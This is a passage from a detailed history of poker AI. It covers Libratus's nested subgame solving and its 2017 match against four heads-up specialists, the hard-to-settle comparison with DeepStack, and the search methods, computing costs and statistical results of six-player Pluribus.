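The basic method treats its estimates as exact limits, which can lead it to choose the worse of two strategies. Suppose the estimates are 1 chip for one hand and 10 for another. One strategy holds the hands to 0.99 and 9.99, within both limits. Another holds them to 1.01 and 0, which exceeds the first limit by 0.01 chips but keeps the second hand 10 chips below its limit. The basic method chooses the first strategy, although the second is almost certainly better if the estimates are at all uncertain. The refined method instead treats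 each alternative payoff as a random amount around the estimate. This made the most difference in the large two-round game with the most detailed blueprint, where exploitability was 30 mbb/game with estimates alone, 23 with re-solving and 11 with the refined method.

Brown and Sandholm also tested nested solving in the small game where rounding a missing bet size had left a program exploitable by 1,465 mbb/game. Nested safe solving reduced this to 119 and nested unsafe solving to 148, so with either method, most of the gain came from solving the position after the actual bet. The allowance for mistakes contributed little here, since exploitability without it was 122.

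### Play against Baby Tartanian8

The full game was too large for exact measurements, so the researchers also played versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, a program of their own that had won the 2016 computer competition. The table shows Libratus's win rates with 95% intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without low-probability actions on the turn and river | 18 ± 21 |
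| Subgame solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| Full subgame solving | 63 ± 28 |

In direct play, the blueprint alone was not measurably better than the older program, Baby Tartanian8. The blueprint's strategy for the last two betting rounds was coarse, and Libratus was not designed to follow it in those rounds. With full subgame solving, Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by a much larger margin than Baby Tartanian8 had managed against its two closest rivals (12 ± 10 and 24 ± 20 mbb/game).

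The version in the second row of the table removes low-probability actions, using a rounding trick similar to Claudico's. Many of these actions are probably mistakes left over from an unfinished calculation, so removing them tends to help against a program that does not adapt. The full version of Libratus did not do this on the last two betting rounds.

The last two rows are surprisingly close. Baby Tartanian8 rounded bets that were not in its abstraction, which had proved highly exploitable in the small-game experiment. Yet Libratus gained only 4 mbb/game from using bet sizes outside the abstraction, well within the margin of error. The small-game figure is for an opponent who seeks out the rounding errors, whereas Libratus only tried to play close to equilibrium.

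These tests covered the blueprint and subgame solving but not the self-improver, which needed opponents who would look for weaknesses over several days.

### The match at the Rivers Casino

Libratus played Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh from January 11 to January 30, 2017. Les and Kim had already faced Claudico. Brown and Sandholm describe all four as top-ten specialists. Spice's *Upping the Ante* quotes Phil Galfond, a professional who ran a poker training site, as saying before the match, "Each of the four would beat me decisively."

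The players agreed to 120,000 hands, 50% more than in 2015, to improve the chance of a statistically significant result. Each played 30,000 hands, with two games running at once. The organizers again used duplicate scoring, dealing mirrored cards to paired players in separate rooms.

The four players shared a prize pool of $200,000. Each received at least $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 was again divided according to how far each finished ahead of the lowest scorer, so beating Libratus would not increase the total. They still shared notes each evening and studied records of the day's hands that Carnegie Mellon gave them.

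The rules on timing favoured the humans. In a public question-and-answer session, *Science AMA Series*, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said that Libratus could not use the time an opponent took to act, while the humans could look for patterns in Libratus's timing. The program also ignored the cards its opponents had held in earlier hands, even those they had shown.

Spice (2017), in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, reported that betting sites had odds of between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 against Libratus, which gave it a 17% to 20% chance of winning. The available evidence gave some support to those odds, since specialists had beaten Claudico and, according to Les, professionals had improved since 2015 by studying with game-theory software.

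### How the match went

Libratus took the lead on the first day. According to IBTimes UK's *Is man or machine better at poker?*, it was $159,288 ahead after 23,340 hands and was beating three of the four players. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reports that the humans then cut the lead to less than $50,000 by the end of the sixth day. Les said they felt "really confident" at that point.

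That night, the humans decided to three-bet every hand. A three-bet is a reraise before the flop, counting the blind as the first bet and the first raise as the second. Players normally reserve it for strong hands and a few bluffs, but the humans believed that a particular reraise size would work well against Libratus. The plan failed, though Les and Kim told Engadget that they had also been unlucky. By the end of the ninth day, after 49,240 hands, Libratus led by $459,154.

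Libratus's lead was about $750,000 at the start of the third week and $1,766,250 at the end. It beat all four players, winning 147 mbb/game overall. Kim lost the least and received about $75,000 of the prize money, followed by McAulay, Chou and Les.

### The players' accounts

The players particularly noticed Libratus's bet sizes. People typically use one or two sizes in a given situation, but Libratus bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* quotes Kim as saying that it mixed "maybe 10 or 15" sizes, which he thought would be far too complicated for a person to do correctly. A player who uses many sizes has to include a suitable share of strong hands and bluffs in each, or the bet size will reveal something about the cards.

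Like Claudico, Libratus limped with some hands. Halfway through the match, Kim told Wired that he felt as if he were playing someone who could see his cards, but he was not accusing the program of cheating.

Several players believed that Libratus was learning how to beat them. In Spice and Allen (2017), *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, Chou says that whenever the players find a weakness, it "disappears the next day". This fits the self-improver's work on preflop bet sizes, but the players were wrong to suspect that Libratus was adapting to their individual styles during play. Sandholm said that it was repairing its own strategy, not exploiting weaknesses in theirs.

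The players also had trouble telling whether a weakness had really disappeared, since a run of good or bad cards could make one seem to come or go. Online professionals normally use software that displays statistics about an opponent's play during a game, but they did not have it in Pittsburgh. McAulay said that without the numbers they couldn't tell whether Libratus was folding less or they were "being paranoid".

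The scores do not show how much the self-improver helped. Libratus won about 93 mbb/game over the first 49,240 hands and about 185 over the rest, but the difference could easily be luck. The overall result implies a standard error of about 80 mbb/game on the difference, which is nearly as large as the difference. The humans may also have played worse as the match went on. Kim said late in the match that frustration had led him to make big mistakes, and by the last day the players mainly wanted to get through their remaining hands.

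### How certain the result is

Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002 for the win, treating all the hands as independent draws from the same distribution. This implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/game and puts Libratus's advantage between roughly 70 and 225 mbb/game, with 95% confidence. Even the low end of that range is above the 50 mbb/game that professionals consider a sizable edge.

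The researchers note that the hands were not strictly independent, because both the humans and Libratus changed their strategies during the match. They give the confidence figures only to show roughly how much luck is involved. The exact p-value therefore deserves little weight, but the conclusion does not depend on it. If the true standard error were 60 instead of 40, the result would still be almost two and a half standard errors above zero.

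The individual results are less certain because each player's 30,000 hands carry a standard error of about 80 mbb/game. The match is therefore weak evidence that Kim played better against Libratus than McAulay did, or that Libratus was better than any player it beat only narrowly.

Libratus has a strong claim to be superhuman in the strict sense, since it beat leading specialists at the game they specialize in. The main reservation is that its margin may have been larger because the players lacked their usual software and played two games at once for 20 days. But they also had three weeks to study a single opponent together, with full records of its play, and never found a strategy that worked for long.

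### Computing hours

Libratus used about 25 million core hours in total, where one core hour is an hour of work by one processor core. Brown and Sandholm break this down as follows:

- about 13 million for exploratory experiments and evaluation;
- about 6 million for the abstraction and the initial blueprint;
- about 3 million for nested subgame solving;
- about 3 million for the self-improver.

A single core would have needed nearly 700 years to compute the blueprint. By the time the match began, the team had used about 15 million core hours, compared with 2 to 3 million for Claudico.

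Libratus ran on Bridges, a supercomputer at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. It used 50 nodes for subgame solving in each game and another 196 for the self-improver. Four players each played two games at once, so the total was 8 × 50 + 196 = 596 nodes. This agrees with the figure of about 600 out of 846 in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Each node had 28 cores, of which Libratus used half, and 128 gigabytes of memory.

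More than half of the 25 million core hours went on experiments and evaluation, so repeating the work with the finished design would take far fewer. Even so, in December 2017, Sandholm and Brown gave the cost of computation as one reason for not arranging further matches between Libratus and other programs.

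## How close the two programs were in 2017

DeepStack's trial against professionals ended seven weeks before Libratus's. In the last two betting rounds, the programs worked in much the same way, by computing a new strategy from the actual pot. Libratus was probably stronger, but nobody can say by how much, because the two never faced the same opponents or took the same tests.

### The dates

| Date | Event |
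|---|---|
| November 7 to December 12, 2016 | DeepStack plays 33 professionals online |
| January 6, 2017 | The DeepStack team posts its paper as a preprint |
| January 11 to 30, 2017 | Libratus plays four specialists in Pittsburgh |
| March 2, 2017 | *Science* publishes the DeepStack paper online |
| December 17, 2017 | *Science* publishes the Libratus paper online |

The trials ended 49 days apart and the journal papers appeared 290 days apart, but the second gap reflects publishing more than research. Newspapers reported Libratus's win as soon as the match ended, though Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans* noted that the results had not yet appeared in a scientific journal. The two results became public 24 days apart, counting from DeepStack's preprint to the last day of Libratus's match.

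The Carnegie Mellon team also described its main technique long before December. The DeepStack paper cites a 2017 workshop paper by Brown and Sandholm on "nested endgame solving", and a longer preprint followed in May. The Alberta group's papers on AIVAT and local best response (LBR) appeared at the same workshop.

Neither trial shows when its program became good enough to win, because a trial's end date also depends on when the organizers start it and how many hands they want. The two groups could have reached that point in either order. But the trials ended only 49 days apart, which is short compared with the 20 months between Claudico's loss and Libratus's win.

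### Why 486 and 147 mbb/game cannot be compared

DeepStack beat its opponents by 486 mbb/game, and Libratus beat its opponents by 147. Murray Campbell, one of the creators of the chess program Deep Blue, told Science News that DeepStack "had a huge margin of victory" (*Winning against a computer isn’t in the cards for poker pros*). The larger margin does not make DeepStack the stronger program, because the two programs played different opponents.

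A program that plays close to an equilibrium wins mainly from its opponents' mistakes. If one group of players makes mistakes that cost 450 mbb/game and another makes mistakes that cost 150, the same program will win three times as much from the first group.

DeepStack's win rate depended heavily on the opponent. It used the same strategy against everyone, but its adjusted win rate against the eleven players who finished ranged from 70 to 1,009 mbb/game. The four who did best against it lost about 126 mbb/game on average, slightly less than Libratus's four specialists lost. Picking the best four after the event also picks the luckiest, so the similar losses don't mean the two groups were equally good. But DeepStack's average would have been far lower against a different selection of its opponents.

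The two programs also played under different conditions. Most of DeepStack's opponents had little chance of a prize, whereas Libratus's four opponents were paid according to their results and could study the program together. Libratus could also repair its blueprint overnight.

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) gives Libratus's result as 147 ± 77 with a 95% interval, compared with DeepStack's 486 ± 40. The intervals are far apart, so luck with the cards explains little of the gap. The players, the conditions or the programs could have caused it, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

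### Carnegie Mellon's objections and Alberta's answer

In their paper on Libratus, Brown and Sandholm object that DeepStack's human opponents did not specialize in heads-up no-limit and that its creators never showed it could beat the leading earlier programs. Libratus had faced specialists and had beaten Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner, by 63 ± 28 mbb/game. In the 2018 paper, Brown and colleagues more bluntly called DeepStack's opponents "non-elite".

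In a public question-and-answer session in December 2017, Sandholm and Brown said that Baby Tartanian8 was available for testing when DeepStack played its human opponents, and that the DeepStack team had just refused a renewed offer of a match between the two programs. They concluded about DeepStack that there was "no indication of it being even the second-best AI for the game". This is one side's account, and it doesn't give the DeepStack team's reasons for refusing.

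The Alberta group had in effect answered the second objection before Carnegie Mellon published it. Moravčík and colleagues argue that matches between programs are a poor guide to how close either is to an equilibrium. In limit hold'em, where researchers can compute exploitability exactly, they report no discernible relationship between match results and exploitability. Their no-limit example is Act1, which was 1,300 mbb/game less exploitable than Slumbot when measured with LBR, although neither program clearly beat the other in direct play. The team therefore used LBR to test DeepStack, and LBR lost in every setting.

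A win over Baby Tartanian8 might also have meant little. Lisý and Bowling expected that program to be highly exploitable, because its designers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's limit on disk space.

Alberta's argument is right about wins and ties, but a loss would have been informative, because an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average. If DeepStack had lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 50 mbb/game over enough hands, a perfect opponent could have won at least that much from it. Like LBR, a match against a strong program could therefore have shown that DeepStack was exploitable, and it might have exposed weaknesses that LBR cannot find.

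Libratus has the opposite gap in its record. The main text of Brown and Sandholm's paper reports exact exploitability in small games and a match against Baby Tartanian8, but no LBR test of the full program. Lisý and Bowling designed LBR to work with programs that solve subgames during play, so the obstacle would have been the computation required. Considering n bet sizes takes about n + 1 times as much computation as playing normally.

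A rough estimate shows how expensive this could get. If Libratus's 3 million core hours of subgame solving all went on the 120,000 hands of the match, it used about 25 core hours per hand. An LBR test with 56 bet sizes over 10,000 hands, the length of one of the DeepStack tests, would then take

57 × 25 × 10,000 ≈ 14 million core hours,

more than half of what the whole project used. A test with only pot-sized and all-in bets would take about 750,000.

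DeepStack and Libratus appear never to have played each other, though a match would have been the most direct comparison. Sandholm and Brown said in 2017 that they saw no point in further matches against programs, because Libratus had already beaten the best earlier program and top human specialists.

### A rebuilt DeepStack against Slumbot

The closest substitute came three years later, in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020). Ryan Zarick and colleagues at the company Minimal AI, with Noam Brown, who was by then at Facebook, rebuilt DeepStack from its published description. Their copy played 150,000 hands against Slumbot, which had won the 2018 annual competition with a strategy computed entirely in advance.

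The copy lost 948,096 chips, or 63 mbb/game, with a standard error of 40. The loss is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, though Zarick and colleagues call it "a considerable margin". The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 141 mbb/game to a gain of about 15. The result suggests, but does not establish, that the copy was weaker than Slumbot.

If the loss was real, Slumbot found a weakness that LBR had missed. The copy beat LBR by 536 ± 68 mbb/game (again one standard error) when LBR could only fold or call, slightly more than the 428 that DeepStack had won in the same setting. Zarick and colleagues report no test in which LBR had more bet sizes. LBR had won the least from the competition programs when it could only fold or call, so this was the easiest of the original tests to pass.

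The loss is stronger evidence about DeepStack if the copy was a good one. The copy's networks were more accurate than the originals on situations held out from training, with average errors of 0.016 of the pot on the turn and 0.028 on the flop, compared with 0.026 and 0.034. Zarick and colleagues also compared how often each program folded as the first player to act, using hand records that the DeepStack team had released. The frequencies differed for only nine of the 169 kinds of starting hand, all of them weak. For example, DeepStack always played a ten and a two of different suits, but the copy folded that hand 62% of the time.

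The comparison covered only the opening decision because Zarick and colleagues thought many of DeepStack's human opponents had played so unsoundly that later decisions were hard to compare. Their view supports Carnegie Mellon's objection to the choice of opponents, but not independently, since Brown contributed to both papers.

The copy also handled the turn differently. DeepStack solves from there to the end of the game and merges similar hands on the river, but its creators never published how it merges them. The copy instead solved only to the end of the turn round and used a new network to estimate the value of the river. Similar opening play can't show whether this change helped or hurt, so the match is weaker evidence about DeepStack than about the copy. It is unclear whether DeepStack's creators have responded to the result.

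Zarick and colleagues then improved the copy to make a program called Supremus. It kept the design of DeepStack's networks and its method of continual re-solving, but changed almost everything else that affects accuracy:

- The team trained the turn network on 20 million situations instead of 10 million and the flop network on 5 million instead of 1 million, and added a river network trained on 50 million.
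- Supremus considered six bet sizes and all-in for its next action, where DeepStack usually considered two and all-in.
- A new variant of CFR left the first 100 iterations out of the average strategy and gave steadily more weight to later ones.
- The solver ran entirely on a graphics card and completed 1,000 iterations on the flop in 0.8 seconds, more than six times as fast as DeepStack.

Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/game over another 150,000 hands, with a standard error of 44. That is 239 mbb/game better than the copy, with a standard error of about 60 on the difference, so the gap is very unlikely to be luck. DeepStack's approach could therefore beat a leading program by a wide margin. If the 2016 version fell short, it was probably because of too little training and too coarse a search, which more computation and engineering could fix.

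Win rates from different matches cannot be added together to rank Libratus against the copy of DeepStack. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/game, Baby Tartanian8 beat Slumbot by 36, and Slumbot beat the copy by 63, which would put Libratus 162 ahead of the copy. The same method gives the wrong result for Modicum, which Brown and colleagues built in 2018. Modicum beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 ± 5, so adding the 36 would predict a win of 42 over Slumbot, but Modicum won by 11 ± 9.

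Libratus was still probably the stronger program. It beat leading specialists and the best earlier program, while nobody showed that DeepStack could beat either. DeepStack probably lost the closest thing it had to a test against a leading program. The size of the gap is unknown.

### Where each program searched

The two methods differed most before the turn, as the table shows.

| Round | DeepStack | Libratus |
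|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | Solves to the end of the round and uses networks for what follows | Follows the blueprint |
| Flop | Solves to the end of the round and uses a network for what follows | Usually follows the blueprint |
| Turn | Solves to the end of the game, merging similar hands on the river | Solves to the end of the game without merging hands |
| River | Solves to the end of the game | Solves to the end of the game |

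Both groups did most of their computing before play, but Carnegie Mellon stored a complete strategy and Alberta stored networks that estimate values.

The two programs handled off-tree bets, whose sizes were not in the program's game tree, differently. DeepStack solved from the actual bet in every round, but its search considered very few bet sizes and its networks introduced some error. Libratus also solved from the actual bet from the turn onward, but before then it usually rounded the bet to a size in its blueprint.

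DeepStack also ran on much less hardware, needing one consumer graphics card while Libratus used 50 supercomputer nodes for each game. It took less computation to prepare, too. Generating the training data for its turn network took about 1.5 million core hours, while Libratus's blueprint and abstraction took about 6 million. Brown and colleagues criticize DeepStack for needing over a million core hours, but they are comparing it with Modicum, which needed fewer than 1,000, not with Libratus. They also acknowledge that DeepStack's kind of network has an advantage when no good blueprint is available, because it learns values for every possible strategy instead of just one.

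From the turn onward, DeepStack and Libratus were much alike. Both limited what the opponent could earn with each hand, and Brown and Sandholm note that both set these limits using estimates, whereas earlier methods had used upper bounds. Unlike DeepStack, Libratus allowed for hands that an opponent could hold only after making a mistake, and it varied its bet sizes from one hand to the next.

Each group says the other reached its technique separately. Moravčík and colleagues describe Libratus's method as having "similarities to continual re-solving, but developed independently". Brown and Sandholm write that DeepStack's creators "independently and concurrently developed an algorithm similar to nested subgame solving". These statements are credible because the groups were rivals with little reason to do each other favours. The dates also support them, since DeepStack's preprint appeared five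 days before Libratus's match began, by which time the Carnegie Mellon team had already used about 15 million core hours.

### Two claims to be first

Amii calls DeepStack the first program to beat professional players at heads-up no-limit hold'em, and Schmid repeated the claim in his 2021 thesis. In a short 2017 paper, Brown and Sandholm call Libratus "the first - and so far only - AI to defeat top human professionals" at the same game.

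Both claims are true because only Libratus's is about "top" professionals. DeepStack had finished playing its professionals a month before Libratus's match began, but those players didn't have to be heads-up specialists. Libratus was the first to beat people who ranked among the best at heads-up no-limit hold'em, which a program must also do to be superhuman in the strict sense.

Press coverage often missed this distinction. AIwire's *More Bad News for Gamblers* (2017) called it "tricky" to work out which program had done what first. Card Player's *Another Poker AI Beats Humans At No-Limit Hold'em* called DeepStack the "second" machine to beat skilled players, apparently because news of Libratus came out earlier. An essay in The Gradient, *Libratus: the world's best poker player*, credited Libratus with the first win over "professional players", although DeepStack had already beaten professionals.

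Which program was ahead also depends on the milestone. Alberta led by 49 days in beating professionals. Carnegie Mellon beat top specialists on January 30, 2017, but DeepStack never played a match of that kind, so the 49 days don't measure Carnegie Mellon's lead on that milestone.

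## Pluribus and six-player poker, 2018–2019

DeepStack and Libratus each played one opponent at a time, but poker tables usually seat about six people. After Libratus's win, Sandholm doubted that a program could do as well against several players at once. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* quotes him as saying, "I never would have imagined we would reach this in my lifetime." He and Brown announced Pluribus on July 11, 2019, a little over 29 months after Libratus's match ended.

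### Why an equilibrium helps less with more than two players

Equilibria are harder to find outside two-player zero-sum games. For two-player games that are not zero-sum, no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game becomes one when you add a dummy player who makes no decisions and loses whatever the other two win between them. Brown and Sandholm write that with more than two players, even the best algorithm guaranteed to find an equilibrium can handle only a handful of strategies per player.

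Even a player who finds an equilibrium might do badly by playing it. *The Lemonade Stand Game* describes an island with twelve places around its beach, numbered like a clock. Three people each choose a place for a stand without seeing the others' choices. In Brown and Sandholm's simplified version, each player wants to be as far as possible from the nearest rival. The stands are in equilibrium when evenly spaced, which is possible in four ways: 12-4-8, 1-5-9, 2-6-10 and 3-7-11.

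Suppose one player has the 12-4-8 arrangement in mind and sets up at 12, another has 1-5-9 in mind and sets up at 5, and the last has 2-6-10 in mind and sets up at 6. Each has played their part in an equilibrium, but the stands at 5 and 6 are next to each other. The player at 5 would do better at 3, three places from each rival, so the three choices together are not an equilibrium. If all three choose an arrangement and a place in it at random, the chance that they end up evenly spaced is

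2/12 × 1/12 = 1/72.

On a ring without fixed places, there are infinitely many equilibria and the chance is zero.

The same problem can cost a player chips in a zero-sum game. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from the other two pays each of them 1 chip. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium. All three choosing heads is also an equilibrium. But if two players follow the second equilibrium and choose heads while the third chooses at random, the third differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 chip a game. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

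The lemonade game began as a contest for programs. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition*, by Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, reports that nine teams took part in each of the first two rounds, in December 2009 and November 2010, and that Carnegie Mellon was among the institutions represented. Martin Zinkevich had earlier helped invent CFR at Alberta, and Michael Bowling later led the DeepStack project. Researchers in both poker groups therefore knew well before 2017 that a third player changes the problem.

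### Winning in practice as the goal

Brown and Sandholm responded by giving up on equilibrium in six-player poker. They tried instead to build a program that consistently beats human opponents in practice, including elite professionals.

Some of CFR's guarantees still hold with more than two players. Each player's average regret still falls to zero, so in the long run no single fixed strategy would have done better against the strategies the others used during the calculation. CFR also learns to avoid *strictly dominated* actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. But the average strategies may not form an equilibrium, and a player using one may lose to opponents who play differently from the simulated ones.

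The case for Pluribus's strength depends almost entirely on its results, because there is no theoretical argument about how much any opponent could win against it. Such an argument exists for two-player programs, and matches against people provide additional evidence.

### Self-play with Linear CFR

Like Libratus, Pluribus has a blueprint strategy for the whole game, which it computed by Monte Carlo CFR without any human games. CFR starts with random play, and the regrets from that first iteration distort the strategy for a long time. In plain CFR every iteration has the same weight, so the first still accounts for 1/T of the total after T iterations. *Linear CFR* gives iteration t a weight of t, which reduces the first iteration's share to

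1 / (1 + 2 + … + T) = 2 / (T(T + 1)).

After 100 iterations, this is about 0.02% instead of 1%.

*Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* illustrates the benefit with three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000 chips. As in the earlier all-in example, the second-best action starts with a large regret, here about 333,333, and each later iteration can reduce it by at most 1 chip before weighting. CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations before it always chooses the best action, and Linear CFR needs 970. Linear CFR weights those iterations from 1 to 970, and the weights add up to about 471,000, which matches the CFR+ count.

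This weighting, unlike the changes in CFR+, also helps when the algorithm samples the game, as it must in six-player poker. But CFR+ seems to overtake Linear CFR in very long runs, and Linear CFR did poorly in a small card game where probably no mistake loses very much.

Pluribus used the weighting only for the first 400 minutes of an eight-day calculation, because after that the extra multiplications were no longer worth the time. Every ten minutes during that period, it multiplied all the regrets so far by a fraction, which was 1/2 the first time, 2/3 the second, 3/4 the third, and so on. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, suggest that Linear CFR made the calculation about three times as fast, and that changes in how the program skipped very poor actions sped it up by another factor of two.

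The blueprint is coarse. After the first betting round, it sorts hands into just 200 buckets per round, whereas Libratus used 2.5 million on the turn. On the flop, a Pluribus bucket contains about 6,400 different situations. A coarse blueprint is enough because Pluribus follows it only before the flop, where the blueprint keeps strategically different hands separate. From the flop onward, Pluribus always searches for a better strategy during play.

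### The two-player search of 2018

Pluribus's search method comes from Modicum, the two-player program that Brown and colleagues built in 2018. At its search limit, Modicum let the simulated opponent choose among several complete strategies for the rest of the hand. DeepStack instead used neural networks to re-estimate the values at that limit whenever the players' ranges changed.

Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 chips instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. If a search stops after the first player's hidden move and assumes an equilibrium reply, every strategy appears equally good, as in the ordinary game.

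Now let the opponent choose at that point between always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors. If the first player's probabilities are r, p and s, the average results against these three strategies are

p − 2s,  2s − r,  2r − 2p.

They are all nonnegative only if p ≥ 2s ≥ r ≥ p, so r and p must be equal and s half as large. The equilibrium strategy is therefore 40% for r, 40% for p and 20% for s. The opponent must choose without knowing the hidden move, just as a poker player must act without seeing the other player's cards.

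Brown and colleagues proved for two-player zero-sum games that this kind of search finds part of an equilibrium if the opponent has enough strategies to choose from and the program has the right values. In practice, a few strategies were enough. In a simplified hold'em that ends after the flop round, they measured how exploitable a program was after an off-tree bet. With one strategy, the search did worse than rounding the bet, but with 16 it did nearly as well as if the abstraction had included the bet. A few strategies give the opponent many options because it chooses separately in each situation where the search stops, so ten strategies and 100 such situations allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

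Modicum needed 700 core hours and 16 gigabytes of memory to compute its blueprint. It played on a four-core processor, comparable to a laptop's, and took about 20 seconds a hand. Baby Tartanian8 had used about 2 million core hours and Slumbot about 250,000. The table shows how three versions of Modicum did against them, in mbb/game with 95% intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
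|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one continuation strategy | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuation strategies | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Most of Modicum's improvement against Baby Tartanian8 came from using search at all, but it won only when the search let the opponent choose among several continuations. Both wins were narrow, and Brown and colleagues thought Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus. Modicum mattered for the six-player game because it made search possible with little computation.

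### How Pluribus searches

In Modicum, only the opponent could choose how to continue, while the searching player had to follow the blueprint. This gave the opponent too much power and made the program play too cautiously. In Pluribus, every player still in the hand, including the program itself, chooses how to continue without seeing the others' choices.

Each player has four *continuation strategies*. One is the blueprint itself. Each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of a different action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version biased toward folding folds about 56% of the time, calls 28% and raises 17%. With three players left, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and Pluribus estimates their values by playing out the rest of the hand.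 The solver treats the choice of strategy as one more action, so players can mix the four.

When more than two players remain on the flop, Pluribus searches only to the start of the turn or just after the second raise, whichever comes first. If only two players remain, or play has reached the turn, it solves to the end of the hand. Before the flop, it searches only when at most four players remain and someone has made a raise that differs by more than $100 from every size in the blueprint. It rounds other preflop raises that aren't in the blueprint to a size that is. Brown and Sandholm estimate that limiting the search depth reduced the required computing power and memory by a factor of at least 100,000.

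Pluribus uses *unsafe* search, which assumes that the other players have followed the strategy it computed for them. As the coin game showed, a program can do very badly when this assumption is wrong. To reduce the risk, Pluribus restarts each search from the beginning of the current betting round and keeps fixed only the actions it has already taken with its actual hand. The search therefore allows for the possibility that the other players may have used a different strategy at any point in the round. Unsafe search also lets Pluribus ignore hands that a player would already have folded, which are most hands at a six-player table, and this makes it about four times as fast.

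Pluribus's play agreed with the conventional poker advice against limping, or just calling the big blind. It tried limping during the blueprint calculation but gradually gave it up for every player except the small blind. Claudico and Libratus had both limped in heads-up play. Pluribus contradicted conventional advice by often making the first bet of a round after ending the previous round with a call. Players call this "donk betting" and generally consider it a mistake, but Pluribus did it far more often than professionals do.

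### What Pluribus cost

Computing the blueprint took eight days on a single 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours. Brown and Sandholm estimated that this would cost about $144 at the cloud-computing rates of the time. Libratus's abstraction and initial blueprint had taken about 6 million core hours, nearly 500 times as many, for a game with only two players.

During play, Pluribus ran on one machine with 28 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, whereas Libratus used 50 such machines for each game. *Let's Read*, a forum commentary on the Pluribus paper, prices the processors and memory at less than $2,000. Each search took between 1 and 33 seconds. When six copies of Pluribus played each other, a hand took about 20 seconds, roughly half the time professionals take.

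The $144 covers one run of the finished design, not the research behind it. Brown and Sandholm chose the raise sizes for the search by looking at what earlier versions of Pluribus had done, so they must have paid for other runs too. Facebook spent $56,000 on the human players alone. Even so, at $144 a run, computing power was no longer an obstacle for anyone who knew how to build such a program.

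### Five professionals and one program

In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals drawn from a pool of 13. The blinds were $50 and $100, and everyone started each hand with $10,000, or 100 big blinds. Four of the 13, Jimmy Chou, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Daniel McAulay, had lost to Libratus. The other nine were Seth Davies, Michael Gagliano, Anthony Gregg, Linus Loeliger, Greg Merson, Nicholas Petrangelo, Sean Ruane, Trevor Savage and Jacob Toole.

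The players used aliases that stayed the same throughout, so they could learn each other's habits without knowing each other's identities. They knew which player was Pluribus. They had no time limit but could not use software to help choose their actions.

The players shared $50,000. Each earned

$(1 + 0.005X)

per hand, where X was their adjusted win rate in mbb/game, limited to the range from −120 to 120. Pay therefore ranged from $0.40 to $1.60 a hand. A player who broke even earned $1, and winning an extra big blind was worth about $5. Players could gain just as much from each other as from Pluribus, as in a normal cash game, so they had no special reason to concentrate on beating the program.

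After the AIVAT adjustment, Pluribus won 48 mbb/game with a standard error of 25, or nearly $5 a hand.

### One professional and five copies

In the other experiment, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series of Poker Main Event in 2000, and Darren Elias, who has won four World Poker Tour titles, each played 5,000 hands this way at home. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000. Elias usually played four tables at once and Ferguson one.

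To reduce the noise further, Brown and Sandholm replayed every hand with a sixth copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted its result from the human's. The copy is playing against itself, so its average result must be zero and the subtraction favours neither side.

| | Five humans, one Pluribus | One human, five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pluribus's advantage (mbb/game) | 47.7 | 32.7 |
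| Standard error | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| One-tailed p-value | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Two-sided 95% interval | −1 to 97 | 3 to 62 |

The two win rates measure different things. The 47.7 mbb/game is one program's winnings from five people, who lost about 10 each on average, while the 32.7 is one person's losses to five copies of the program, which won about 7 each.

Elias lost 40 mbb/game with a standard error of 22, and Ferguson lost 25 with a standard error of 20. The difference is too small to show that Ferguson played better. Brown and Sandholm suggest that luck, skill or Ferguson's habit of folding in difficult situations might explain the difference.

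### How strong the evidence is

Facebook AI (2019) announced that Pluribus "won decisively", but the result against five professionals does not support "decisively". The win is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which considers only the possibility that Pluribus was ahead. In a two-tailed test, the p-value is about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the 95% interval just includes zero. A one-tailed test is defensible because the question was whether the program could win, but the evidence is weak if the conclusion depends on which test is used. By comparison, Libratus's win had a p-value of 0.0002.

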